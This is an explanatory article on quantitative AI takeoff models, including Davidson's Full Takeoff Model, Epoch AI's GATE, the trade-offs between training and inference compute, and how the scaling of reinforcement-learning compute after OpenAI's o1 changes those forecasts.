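# How Reasoning Models and Reinforcement-Learning Scaling Changed Models of AI Takeoff

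## How takeoff models treated compute before reasoning models

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from automating part of AI research to greatly exceeding human experts. Nobody has seen one, so people use takeoff models to estimate how long it might last. These are sets of equations, usually solved by simulation, that describe how the resources going into AI affect its capability and how that capability in turn affects the resources. The length matters because governments, companies and safety researchers would have time to react during a ten-year takeoff but almost none during one that lasted a few months.

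Forecasters call most quantitative takeoff models compute-centric. Compute is the amount of arithmetic that computer chips do, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Until late 2024, most of these models represented an AI system by one number, the FLOP used to train it, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. Companies then began to release reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. Companies train these models largely by trial and error. Some of their capability comes from an additional stage of training, and some from the compute they use while answering. The older equations had no separate term for the additional training and gave only a minor role to compute used while answering.

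### Training, running and the single number

A language model works on tokens, short chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, towards values that predict better. Pretraining compute is the FLOP this takes. Inference is running a finished model, and inference compute covers every such use, whether for customers, research or producing training data. A developer can train a model once and then copy it freely, but each copy needs chips to run on.

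Better algorithms, data and training methods let a developer reach the same performance with fewer FLOP, and modellers call that saving software efficiency. They fold it into one quantity:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

The base year is arbitrary. If 2025 software gets as much out of one FLOP as 2020 software got out of ten, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 counts as 10²⁷ effective FLOP with 2020 as the base year.

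The simplest forecast of this kind came in 2023 from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress. Epoch multiplied projected spending on a training run by the FLOP a dollar buys and by algorithmic progress, then estimated when the product would pass a fixed requirement for "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. The requirement came from a thought experiment about how much training a model would need before a human judge, reading a text about as long as a scientific paper, could no longer reliably tell its work from an expert's. With default settings, the forecast gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, a figure Epoch explicitly declined to present as its overall opinion.

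In that forecast, spending, chips and algorithms follow their historical trends regardless of what AI can do in the meantime. Even an AI system that could do half of an AI researcher's job would not change those trends. A takeoff model has to include the effect of AI's abilities on them.

### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

The best-known attempt is the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson developed at the grantmaker then named Open Philanthropy and described in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). His measure of takeoff is broader than the automation of AI research. He counts the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that the automation would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation.

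The simulation moves forward in small time steps. At each step, it calculates the effective compute of the world's largest training run by multiplying software efficiency, FLOP per dollar, and dollars spent. The growth rate of effective compute is therefore the sum of the growth rates of these three factors.

The model then uses effective compute to estimate how many tasks AI can do. Davidson's best guess was that full automation would take 10³⁶ effective FLOP, measured against 2020 algorithms, and that 20% automation would take 10³². He calls the difference the effective FLOP gap. It is four orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a factor of 10,000. He acknowledges that the evidence for the size of the gap was thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more jumps like it might cross the gap, which suggests about five OOMs. Correlations between brain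 size and IQ in humans suggested about two OOMs. If some jobs can only be learned by practising tasks that take weeks or months of thought, the gap would be more than five OOMs. He settled on four and treated anything from one to eight as plausible.

The feedback comes from AI taking over a share x of the tasks in AI research. Human researchers can then concentrate on the rest, so research output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). If AI labour on the automated tasks becomes plentiful, output rises further, until the remaining human tasks limit it. Under Davidson's best guess about how severe this bottleneck is, output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − x)³. Automating 20% of the work therefore multiplies research output by between 1.25 and about 2, automating half by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters by 4 to 64. These boosts are immediate, but faster research also uses up the easier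 ideas sooner, so the same effort produces less progress later. How quickly progress per unit of effort falls depends on the returns to software research.

The extra research raises software efficiency and FLOP per dollar, which increase the effective compute of the next training run, and that run automates more tasks. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a short guide to the mathematics, presents the same structure as three linked production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each takes capital, human labour and effective compute as inputs. In software research, experiment compute, the chips researchers use to test ideas, takes the place of capital, and a shortage of it can slow progress no matter how many AI researchers are working.

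Davidson ran the calculation in stages. Dividing a gap of four orders of magnitude by human-driven growth of about half an order of magnitude a year gives a takeoff of eight years. Modeling human investment more carefully, with more of its bottlenecks, lengthens this to about twelve. Adding AI's own contribution to research and to the economy shortens it to about five. When he drew all the uncertain inputs at random in 10,000 simulations, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with one run in ten under 0.8 years and one in ten over 12.5. The feedback loop shortens takeoff by a factor of roughly two and a half, while the guesses fed into the model spread the answer across more than a factor of ten. The two inputs that mattered most were the requirements for full automation and the size of the gap.

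### GATE

Epoch AI's later model, *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), appeared in March 2025, six months after the first reasoning model, but it treats compute as earlier models did. It describes a whole economy in which an imaginary planner decides how much output to consume and how much to invest in chips, hardware and software research, and ordinary capital. The planner also decides how to divide the world's effective compute between training and inference at every moment.

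Compute that goes to training accumulates into the largest training run, C. The share of tasks that AI can perform then depends on C through an explicit rule. Below a starting level C₀ the share stays at its initial value f₀. Above the requirement for full automation, T, it is 100%. In between it climbs in a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

share automated = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

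Each tenfold increase in effective compute between C₀ and T automates the same additional share of the economy. Epoch's team uses this curve for convenience and notes that any other curve from compute to automation could replace it.

Inference compute determines how much of each automated task gets done. The planner assigns some of it to a task, and the number of "digital workers" on that task is the assigned compute divided by the compute one worker needs to run, which is higher for harder tasks. Labor on an automated task is the sum of its human and digital workers, and tasks that AI cannot yet do continue to limit total output.

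In GATE, growth in software efficiency depends on the current level of efficiency and on money invested in software research, and the equations do not distinguish work done by humans from work done by AIs. Automation speeds up research by making the economy richer, which leads the planner to invest more. This is simpler than the description given by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which groups GATE with the Full Takeoff Model as models that split research into tasks and automate them one by one. GATE's approach is reasonable for studying growth across the world economy, but it is much less suited to a takeoff inside one company, where AI researchers might speed up algorithms long before the effect appears in output figures.

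GATE shows that better software immediately gets more out of every chip already installed, while better chips help only those who buy them. This difference matters for any fast takeoff. The studies GATE draws on find that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months.

### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical lab uses 10³⁰ FLOP for a training run, with software 10,000 times as efficient as in 2020. Its effective compute is 10³⁴ FLOP. Davidson's two thresholds are 10³² FLOP for 20% automation and 10³⁶ for full automation, and under GATE's rule, automation rises in a straight line between them on a log scale. The lab's run is halfway between the thresholds, so its model can perform 60% of cognitive tasks.

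For the number of copies, suppose that the run lasted 10⁷ seconds, a little under four months. The lab's chips must then deliver 10²³ FLOP per second. Once training ends they are free to run the model. Davidson's estimate for one human-level AI was 10¹⁶ FLOP per second with 2020 algorithms. Efficient software stretches the chips' output here too, to the equivalent of 10²⁷ FLOP per second, and dividing by 10¹⁶ gives 100 billion runnable copies. (The example holds the need per copy constant, though in GATE it varies with the task.)

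| Change to the lab | Effective training compute | Tasks AI can do | Chips for running, FLOP per second | Runnable copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10³⁴ | 60% | 10²³ | 100 billion |
| Ten times the training compute | 10³⁵ | 80% | 10²³ | 100 billion |
| Ten times the chips for running | 10³⁴ | 60% | 10²⁴ | 1 trillion |
| Ten times the software efficiency | 10³⁵ | 80% | 10²³ | 1 trillion |

In these takeoff models, more training makes an AI more capable but doesn't change how many copies can run. Adding chips to run it increases only the number of copies. Better software improves both. An AI trained with 10³⁴ FLOP of effective compute is equally capable whether that total comes from a huge run on mediocre algorithms or a modest run on excellent ones.

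The number of copies is so large because the assumed training requirement is so high. The same calculation for a run of 10³⁶ effective FLOP gives ten trillion copies, which matches the figure Davidson reports for the moment of full automation. This explains why he found that a shortage of chips for running AIs rarely delayed automation. With a requirement of 10²⁸, the calculation gives only 100,000 copies. Davidson warned that if the requirement was below 10²⁸, there might be too few AIs to speed up research much.

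### Where the older models already allowed for thinking time

The separation in the table was never absolute. Even in January 2023, in a post on the draft report, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson pointed out that the world would have a great deal of spare inference compute before it could train a human-level AI, and that developers might use it to improve the performance of weaker systems. He named three existing techniques: having the model write out its reasoning, sampling many answers and keeping the best, and searching through a tree of possible moves. The Full Takeoff Model includes this as an option, which moves its best-guess date for full automation about five years earlier. GATE has a similar "inference multiplier", which lets extra inference substitute for a larger training run, within limits and at an exchange rate that users can set.

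These modellers foresaw that a model could do better by computing for longer. They converted extra inference into an equivalent amount of additional training, up to a cap, and the single number still determined everything.

Training after pretraining got less attention. In a footnote, *GATE* lists pretraining, synthetic data, learning from human feedback and task-specific training as phases of one continuous process, and adds all of their compute to the same total. This was harmless while pretraining took nearly all of the compute. Davidson left data and training environments (the tasks, software and graders an AI can practise with) out of his model. He listed the omission as a limitation and noted that data and environments could make takeoff slower or faster, depending on how long they take to build.

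### Yardsticks for capability

Effective compute measures how much went into a model, so forecasters need a separate measure of what the model can do to check whether the mapping from compute to automation is right. Two such measures have become common.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need to do the task. METR gives the model tasks with measured or estimated human completion times, and fits a curve of success against task length.

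The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Its statistical method estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models that have not all taken the same tests.

Davidson took his estimate of the compute needed for full automation from an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra, which reasoned from the computing power of the human brain. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also uses effective compute as its main quantity, but sets the requirement by extrapolating METR's time horizon. The group says that compute and algorithms have both advanced faster than Davidson expected, and that putting the newer data into his model moves its median date for human-level AI from the 2040s to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

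### What o1 showed

OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. The company had added a large stage of reinforcement learning (RL) after pretraining. In RL, the model attempts a problem, a grader or an automatic check scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes outputs like the successful ones more likely. This training taught o1 to produce a long chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps written as tokens, before giving its answer.

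The announcement included two charts, which the philosopher Toby Ord discusses in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Both showed accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school pupils. In one, accuracy rose with the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning. In the other, it rose as the model thought for longer and used more compute during the test. Both charts had logarithmic compute axes, so each equal step to the right multiplied the compute by the same factor.

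This evidence was narrow. It came from one company, one model, and a subject where a short answer is either right or wrong, which suits both RL and long reasoning. But it added two curves to the existing one for pretraining. At about the same time, unnamed employees of leading labs were telling reporters that pretraining runs well beyond the scale of GPT-4 had brought only modest gains. Ord suggested a shortage of high-quality text as a possible reason, and added that growth in pretraining might have slowed without having stopped.

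After o1, forecasters had to track pretraining, RL and inference compute. RL and inference compute overlap, because a model has to run to produce the attempts that are graded in RL. The simplest approach is to count the compute used for those attempts as RL compute, because their purpose is to change the model.

In the worked example, capability and the number of copies are no longer separate once thinking time can vary. If the lab makes its model think ten times as long, the same 60%-capable system may be able to do some tasks it couldn't do before, but the number of copies falls from 100 billion to about 10 billion. RL compute adds to the training total, but the older calibrations don't measure how much a FLOP of RL increases capability compared with a FLOP of pretraining.

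The Forethought essay also distinguishes where the extra inference happens. Ord divides a model's life into pretraining, post-training (which includes RL) and deployment. Users pay for inference at deployment each time they use the model. The amount can be adjusted to the task, from a thousand times the usual for a hard proof to hardly any for a casual question. More inference per copy also reduces the number of copies a lab can serve. Scaling it by a factor of 100 leaves chips for only 1% as many. The first human-level systems might then cost more to run than the people they could replace, which would reduce their immediate effect.

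When a lab uses inference during training, it pays for the extra thinking once instead of every time someone uses the model. A lab might have an expensive, slow-thinking model write huge numbers of proofs and programs, keep those that pass a check, and train the next model on them. It might then repeat the cycle, training each new model to do quickly what its predecessor could do only with long deliberation. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, using search to improve on the moves its neural network first suggested, then training the network to suggest the improved moves. Ord expected labs to use inference in both training and deployment. He considered the effects of using it in training harder to predict, with possibilities ranging from a revival of ordinary pretraining to explosive growth in capability.

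Heavy inference at deployment and heavy inference during training have nearly opposite effects in a takeoff model. The first raises the compute needed to run each copy, so a lab that has just trained a breakthrough system can run fewer automated researchers. The second improves the model and leaves the compute needed per copy about the same. Older takeoff models had one term for training compute and one for software, so a forecaster who overlooked the compute used to generate training data would attribute the gain to better algorithms.

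## Trading training compute for thinking time

A lab can improve an AI's answers by training the model more or by letting it compute for longer on each question. Up to a point, one can replace the other, so a model with a tenth of another's training compute can match it by thinking for long enough. Forecasters need to know how much extra thinking replaces a given amount of training, and when the substitution stops working. This tradeoff also affects how many human-level systems a lab could run when it first builds one.

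### Ways to spend more inference, and why each runs out

The simplest way to give a model more thinking time is to lengthen its chain of thought. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, call this sequential scaling, because each step can build on or correct earlier ones. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), estimated the effect on Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic reasoning model that reinforcement learning had taught to make good use of chains up to 30 times as long. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, the longer chains raised its score by 28 percentage points, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase in tokens.

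Longer chains stop helping for several reasons. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and it tends to use that text less reliably as it grows. If the answer depends on a fact the model never learned, more steps are unlikely to produce it.

A lab can also draw many independent answers and keep the best. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts, averaged over a benchmark's problems, is:

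pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of half the problems and no chance on the rest. One attempt at each problem gives an expected score of 5%, ten attempts give 33%, and a hundred or a million give 50%. Assuming a 5% chance on every problem would wrongly predict 99% after a hundred attempts. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) avoids that error by modeling how difficulty varies across problems.

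Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognize the correct attempt. A computer can do this with little compute for a formal proof, or for a program that has to pass tests. For most other work, something has to choose among the candidates, and its mistakes limit the success rate. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyzes this with a simplified mathematical model, in which drawing more samples beats more training when the task is easy enough and the system scoring the answers is good. The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

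Search combines the two approaches. The model proposes several next steps, estimates how promising each one is, and uses its compute to explore the best ones. This works very well in board games, where the rules limit the possible moves and the result of a game is clear. Open-ended text has far more possible continuations at each point, and it is much harder to tell early whether a line of reasoning is going well. Even in games, the gains shrink as play approaches perfection.

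### Curves of equal capability

Researchers measure this trade-off by plotting training compute against inference compute and joining the combinations that reach the same score. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) presents an early set of these curves for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 agents with AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play learning method, and saved 2,800 snapshots from different points in training. He then let some of the 9×9 agents search between 1 and 512 positions per move.

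The curves were close to straight lines on logarithmic axes. Ten times as much training compute replaced about fifteen times as much compute during play, until the search had shrunk to a single position. Jones was surprised that one could replace the other so easily, because compute during play had seemed much cheaper. His explanation was that training has to improve play in every position the agent might meet, while search only has to find a good move in the current position.

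*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a survey for Epoch AI, examined five techniques for exchanging one kind of compute for the other. It defined a technique's span as the range over which an order of magnitude (OOM) of one kind of compute could replace at least a sixth of an OOM of the other. Most techniques saved about one OOM of training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than one OOM of the other. Combining techniques could raise the saving to two or three OOMs, though techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other.

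In a replication of Jones's experiment, the rate at which search could replace training depended on how strong the agent already was. Among weak agents, saving one order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute required a little over 1.6 OOMs of extra search. Near perfect play, 1.1 OOMs of extra search saved 1.6 OOMs of training, and at perfect play the tradeoff disappeared.

The largest tradeoffs came from programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. With unlimited attempts, six orders of magnitude more inference compute could save about three orders of magnitude of training compute. This estimate is shaky because it extrapolates the fitted curve over twice the range of the data, and the gains from more attempts did run out on a set of mathematics problems. When the system could submit only ten programs per problem, 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute saved one order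 of magnitude of training compute.

Villalobos and Atkinson could not plot a tradeoff curve for chain-of-thought reasoning, because in 2023 developers mostly either used the technique or didn't. Reasoning models with adjustable effort have since made it possible to measure that curve.

### Data from reasoning models

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a fellowship project with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) used public benchmark results to group models into bands by training compute and compare the average score of the ten best runs at each token budget. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, models trained with around 10²⁵ FLOP needed about 111,000 output tokens to reach 70%, while models trained with around 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference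 as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but his two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

A test of reasoning over long documents gave a similar result. Models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed ten times as many tokens to reach the same score as models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. Across the benchmarks, the combinations of tokens and training compute that give equal scores form rough L shapes. Near the bend of the L, more of one can make up for less of the other, but along the arms, adding more of the plentiful one barely raises the score unless the other also increases.

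The last column of this table gives the number of OOMs of training compute that one OOM of extra inference replaces.

| Source | Task | Training saved (OOMs) | Extra inference (OOMs) | Worth of one OOM of inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex, 9×9 board | 1 | 1.2 | 0.85 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Hex, weak play | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Hex, near-perfect play | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
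| Villalobos and Atkinson | Programming, ten submissions | 1 | 1.45 | 0.7 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | Programming, unlimited attempts | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Ruiloba Portilla | GPQA Diamond | 1 | 1.2 (tokens) | 0.85 |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Long-document reasoning | 1 | 1 (tokens) | 1 |

The results from a board game and a science exam agree, which is encouraging, but the last two rows are weaker evidence than they look. They count tokens instead of FLOP, and a bigger model uses more FLOP per token. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, as in the standard recipe, the 10²⁵ model uses about three times as many FLOP per token as the smaller model. The smaller model's 14-fold disadvantage in tokens would then be only four- or fivefold in compute. The bands also mix models of different ages, so some of the higher bands' advantage probably comes from better algorithms. For most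 closed models, the training compute is an outside estimate.

Two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger one used about nine times as much training compute. Ruiloba Portilla compared how much each model's scores rose between its low and high effort settings. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose about five times as much as the smaller one's for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools to help customers, the smaller model gained more.

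He concludes from this that thinking replaces training best on harder, longer tasks, but the slopes suggest the opposite. When the larger model gains more from each extra token, the smaller one falls further behind as both think longer. This matters for takeoff because AI research is more like SciCode than customer service.

The rate at which scores rise with tokens has not changed consistently from one half-year to the next. Scores at a given token budget have gone up, and the budget at which they peak has generally grown, but returns diminish in every period. Models may therefore be able to benefit from more thinking time than before without gaining more from each additional token.

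How long a model will think also affects which model a lab should train. By standard approximations, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and drawing k samples takes about 2Nk FLOP per token of output length. For the same inference budget, a model with 7 billion parameters can therefore produce ten samples while one with 70 billion produces one. Roberts and colleagues fitted a model of this tradeoff to 106 small language models and found that repeated sampling favors much smaller models trained on much more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained some of these models, which beat conventional ones at equal inference budgets. All of the models had under a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. If the result holds at larger scales, two models trained with the same FLOP could perform very differently with repeated sampling, and a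 takeoff model that tracks only training compute would treat them as equal.

### The trade as a formula

In his essay for Forethought, Ord condensed the early evidence into a rule of thumb:

effective OOMs = OOMs of pretraining compute + 0.7 × OOMs of extra inference

A model pretrained with 10²⁵ FLOP that thinks 100 times as long would perform like one pretrained with 10^(25 + 0.7 × 2), or about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An updated version of the formula in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) replaces the 0.7 coefficient with a range of about 0.5 to 1, since ten times the inference is worth between 3 and 10 times the pretraining. The same model would then perform like one pretrained with 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The formula also needs a cap, because gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude of extra inference.

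Longer thinking increases the compute used for every answer. For example, training a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters on ten trillion tokens, which Ord gives as roughly GPT-4's scale, would take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the approximations above, and a 1,000-token answer would take 2 × 10¹⁵. With a coefficient of 0.7, matching the performance gained from ten times the training compute would require 10^(1/0.7), or about 27 times as much thinking, which comes to 27,000 tokens and 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per answer. The larger training run would instead require an additional 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The extra thinking would add up to that much after about ten billion answers.

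Longer thinking takes far less compute than more training for someone with one hard problem, but more training takes less for a popular chatbot. Either could take less for a lab using the model for research. If the lab ran 100,000 copies, each writing 100 tokens per second, it would reach the break-even point of ten billion answers' worth of tokens in about ten months. That point drops to about 3 billion answers if the coefficient is 0.5 and rises to about 30 billion if it is 1.

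To match a model with 100 times the training compute, the lab would need about 720 times as much thinking. That is near the limit of what Villalobos and Atkinson expected from combining techniques on tasks whose answers can't be easily checked. Ord's illustration assumes a larger trade, in which a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times the inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Few of the measured curves support a trade that large.

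### What a logarithmic axis hides

Most charts of inference scaling have a logarithmic compute axis, as o1's did, so gains that look the same can take very different amounts of compute. Suppose a model scores 40% with 1 unit of compute and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase. Reaching 50% takes 9 more units, reaching 60% takes another 90, and reaching 70% takes another 900.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), also by Ord, contrasts this with the familiar chart of Moore's law, where a logarithmic vertical axis makes exponential growth look modest. A logarithmic horizontal axis makes slowing gains look steady. Ord also pointed out that a straight line on such a chart is weak evidence of good reasoning, because other researchers got roughly straight lines between scores of about 20% and 80% by running a model up to thousands of times on each problem and keeping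 the best answer. He guessed that o1 was doing better than this kind of brute force, but outsiders couldn't check because OpenAI had left the numbers off its compute axis.

OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, shows how much this can matter. It scored up to 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people, while the best o1 result was 32%. But to score 88%, o3 used over 1,000 times as much inference as o1's low setting, at about $3,000 for a puzzle that a person would solve for $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the benchmark. Ord (2025) noted in April that the benchmark's organizers had raised their cost estimate for the cheaper o3 setting from $20 to $200 per puzzle, which presumably raised the estimate for the more expensive setting to $30,000.

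There are two good replies to this. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the price of a given capability falls quickly, so the high costs may not last. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility of thresholds. If a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query couldn't, the slow growth in average scores would be irrelevant. Pretraining also has logarithmic returns, as in GATE's automation curve, but a lab pays for it only once.

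Ord would count a steeper curve or a higher plateau as real progress. He reproduces a METR chart that plots scores on machine-learning research tasks against the time allowed, in which human experts' scores climb more steeply than those of any model tested. Those models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but the slope is useful to watch because it measures how much a system gains from working longer on the kind of task that drives a takeoff.

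### How many human-level systems at first

If the first human-level systems depend on heavy inference, fewer copies can run, and Ord expects their immediate impact to be smaller. In the updated report he adds that a lab whose model thinks 100 times as long could instead run the same number of copies, each 100 times slower, and get the same total work per day. He sees a benefit in the smaller initial impact, since safety researchers could study the systems, and policymakers could see them at work, before they transformed the economy.

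How much the reduction matters depends on the starting point. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that a company could run millions of copies of a new model on the chips that trained it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. At the low end of both figures, a million copies working at ten times human speed would do the work of ten million people. Cutting that by a factor of 100 would leave the equivalent of 100,000 people, still many times the research staff of any AI lab.

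The comparison also leaves out timing. At a coefficient of 0.7, thinking 100 times as long improves a model about as much as 25 times the pretraining compute. Training compute for frontier models has been growing by a factor of four to five a year, according to estimates that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite, so pretraining alone would take at least two more years to match that. Ord thinks this growth has since slowed, which would make the wait longer. Inference scaling therefore brings the first human-level systems sooner but makes them scarce, so a takeoff that starts with them would begin earlier and more gently.

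Scarcity would also matter less inside a lab than outside it. Villalobos and Atkinson pointed out in 2023 that companies might use expensive, amplified models to speed up their own AI research even if they couldn't afford to offer them to the public. An automated researcher that costs more than a human one could still be worth running if it helped the lab develop its next model sooner.

Ord's alternative is to spend the inference compute during training, and the older measurements suggest how much compute that might take. In Hex, ten times the training compute cut the compute needed per move by a factor of 15. Villalobos and Atkinson expected that on most tasks a lab could cut inference compute by at least a factor of 10 by using 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

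This method worked well for AlphaGo Zero. After 40 days of learning from its own search, the network reached an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 3,055 without any search, about the level of a human professional. With search it reached 5,185, well above any human. Training had let the network play at a professional level with little computation, but its strongest play still required a lot of search. If language models behave similarly, Ord's two scenarios would happen in sequence. A new level of ability would first appear in a few copies that each need a lot of compute, and further training would then reduce that compute enough for many copies to run.

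How soon this happens depends on how well the method carries over from Go. In October 2025, Ord wrote that no lab had visibly repeated the cycle with language models, which he took as a reason for doubt. In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla found conditions that would favor it. Models have been getting smaller relative to their training compute by about 40% a year, and the cost of running them at a given level of ability has been falling fast. He could not tell from public data whether any lab was running the cycle.

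## How far reinforcement-learning compute scales

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses inference compute during training because the model has to write its attempts before anything can grade them. RL compute grew about tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, which came out about four months apart. It could grow that fast because RL started out using far less compute than pretraining. Once the two use similar amounts, scaling RL further greatly increases total training compute, so a takeoff model needs an estimate of how much capability the extra RL compute adds.

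### One step of RL

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained their main model, which had 8 billion parameters, on about 53,000 math problems with known answers. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, writing up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of answer per attempt. In the simplest version, a program gave each correct answer a score of 1 and each wrong answer 0.

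The training procedure then subtracts the average score for that problem from each attempt's score. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The update makes tokens in the right attempts more likely and tokens in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every number is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens in 98% of cases when the model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving the problem, and in 85% of cases when it has a 99% chance. The model therefore learns mostly from problems it can solve some of the time, so RL needs a capable pretrained model to start from and harder problems as the model improves.

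In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go*, Wilhelm (2026) divides RL post-training compute into generating attempts, updating the model and evaluating the results. Checking a math answer takes almost no compute, but using another large model as the judge can take a lot. By the earlier approximations for generating and training on a token, a full-length step in Khatri and colleagues' setup takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to generate 11 million tokens and 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train on them. A larger model needs more FLOP per token, so the same compute allows fewer attempts or updates. Two labs could report the same RL compute but divide it very differently, so Wilhelm wants researchers to publish the breakdown.

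### How big the RL stage has been

Few labs publish their RL compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) collects the early evidence, including an estimate that the Chinese lab DeepSeek used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the RL stage of R1, or about 20% of the pretraining compute of V3, R1's base model. Khatri and colleagues give a much lower share, 3.75%, for R1-Zero, a related model. They start from the 100,000 GPU-hours of RL that DeepSeek reported, while Epoch's estimate depends on an outside guess that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens. The lower figure is probably closer for R1-Zero.

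Two disclosures show how quickly RL's share of training compute rose. At the July 2025 launch of Grok 4, xAI showed a chart with RL compute about as large as pretraining compute, though it gave no absolute numbers. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it had scaled RL by a factor of 20 on the same pretrained model. The model's post-training compute then exceeded its pretraining compute.

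| Model | RL compute | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10²⁰ FLOP | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10²³ FLOP | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 100,000 GPU-hours | 3.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 20% |
| Grok 4 | not published | about 100% |
| Composer 1.5 | not published | over 100%, counting all post-training |

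The top two rows understate the compute needed to build a reasoning model from scratch. Microsoft and Nvidia had already trained these models on reasoning traces written by o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, so other labs had already done some of the RL. OpenAI has never published absolute compute figures for o1 or o3. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that the whole industry was spending little on RL, and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains.

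### The one-time boost

To see why RL compute could grow so quickly, suppose a lab keeps pretraining compute fixed at 100 units and multiplies RL compute by ten with each new model.

| Pretraining | RL | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 100 | 10 | 110 | 1.09× |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 1.8× |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2× |

RL compute grows by a factor of 100 over the first three rows, while total training compute only doubles. The next tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by 5.5, and the one after that by about nine. Epoch AI estimated that total training compute was growing about 4× per year. At that rate, the first two tenfold increases would take about six months together, the third would take 15 months, and the fourth 19 months. The jump from o1 to o3 took four months. After the fourth increase, RL compute can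 grow only about as fast as total training compute.

Epoch AI expected RL compute to catch up with that of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year, after which progress in reasoning models might slow. Grok 4's chart suggests that xAI caught up within months. Cursor's numbers also fit the table. If using 20 times as much RL compute brought Composer 1.5's RL stage to about the size of its pretraining run, the earlier RL stage was about 5% of pretraining, and total compute roughly doubled. Cursor's next large step requires a bigger compute budget. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, announced that Cursor was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

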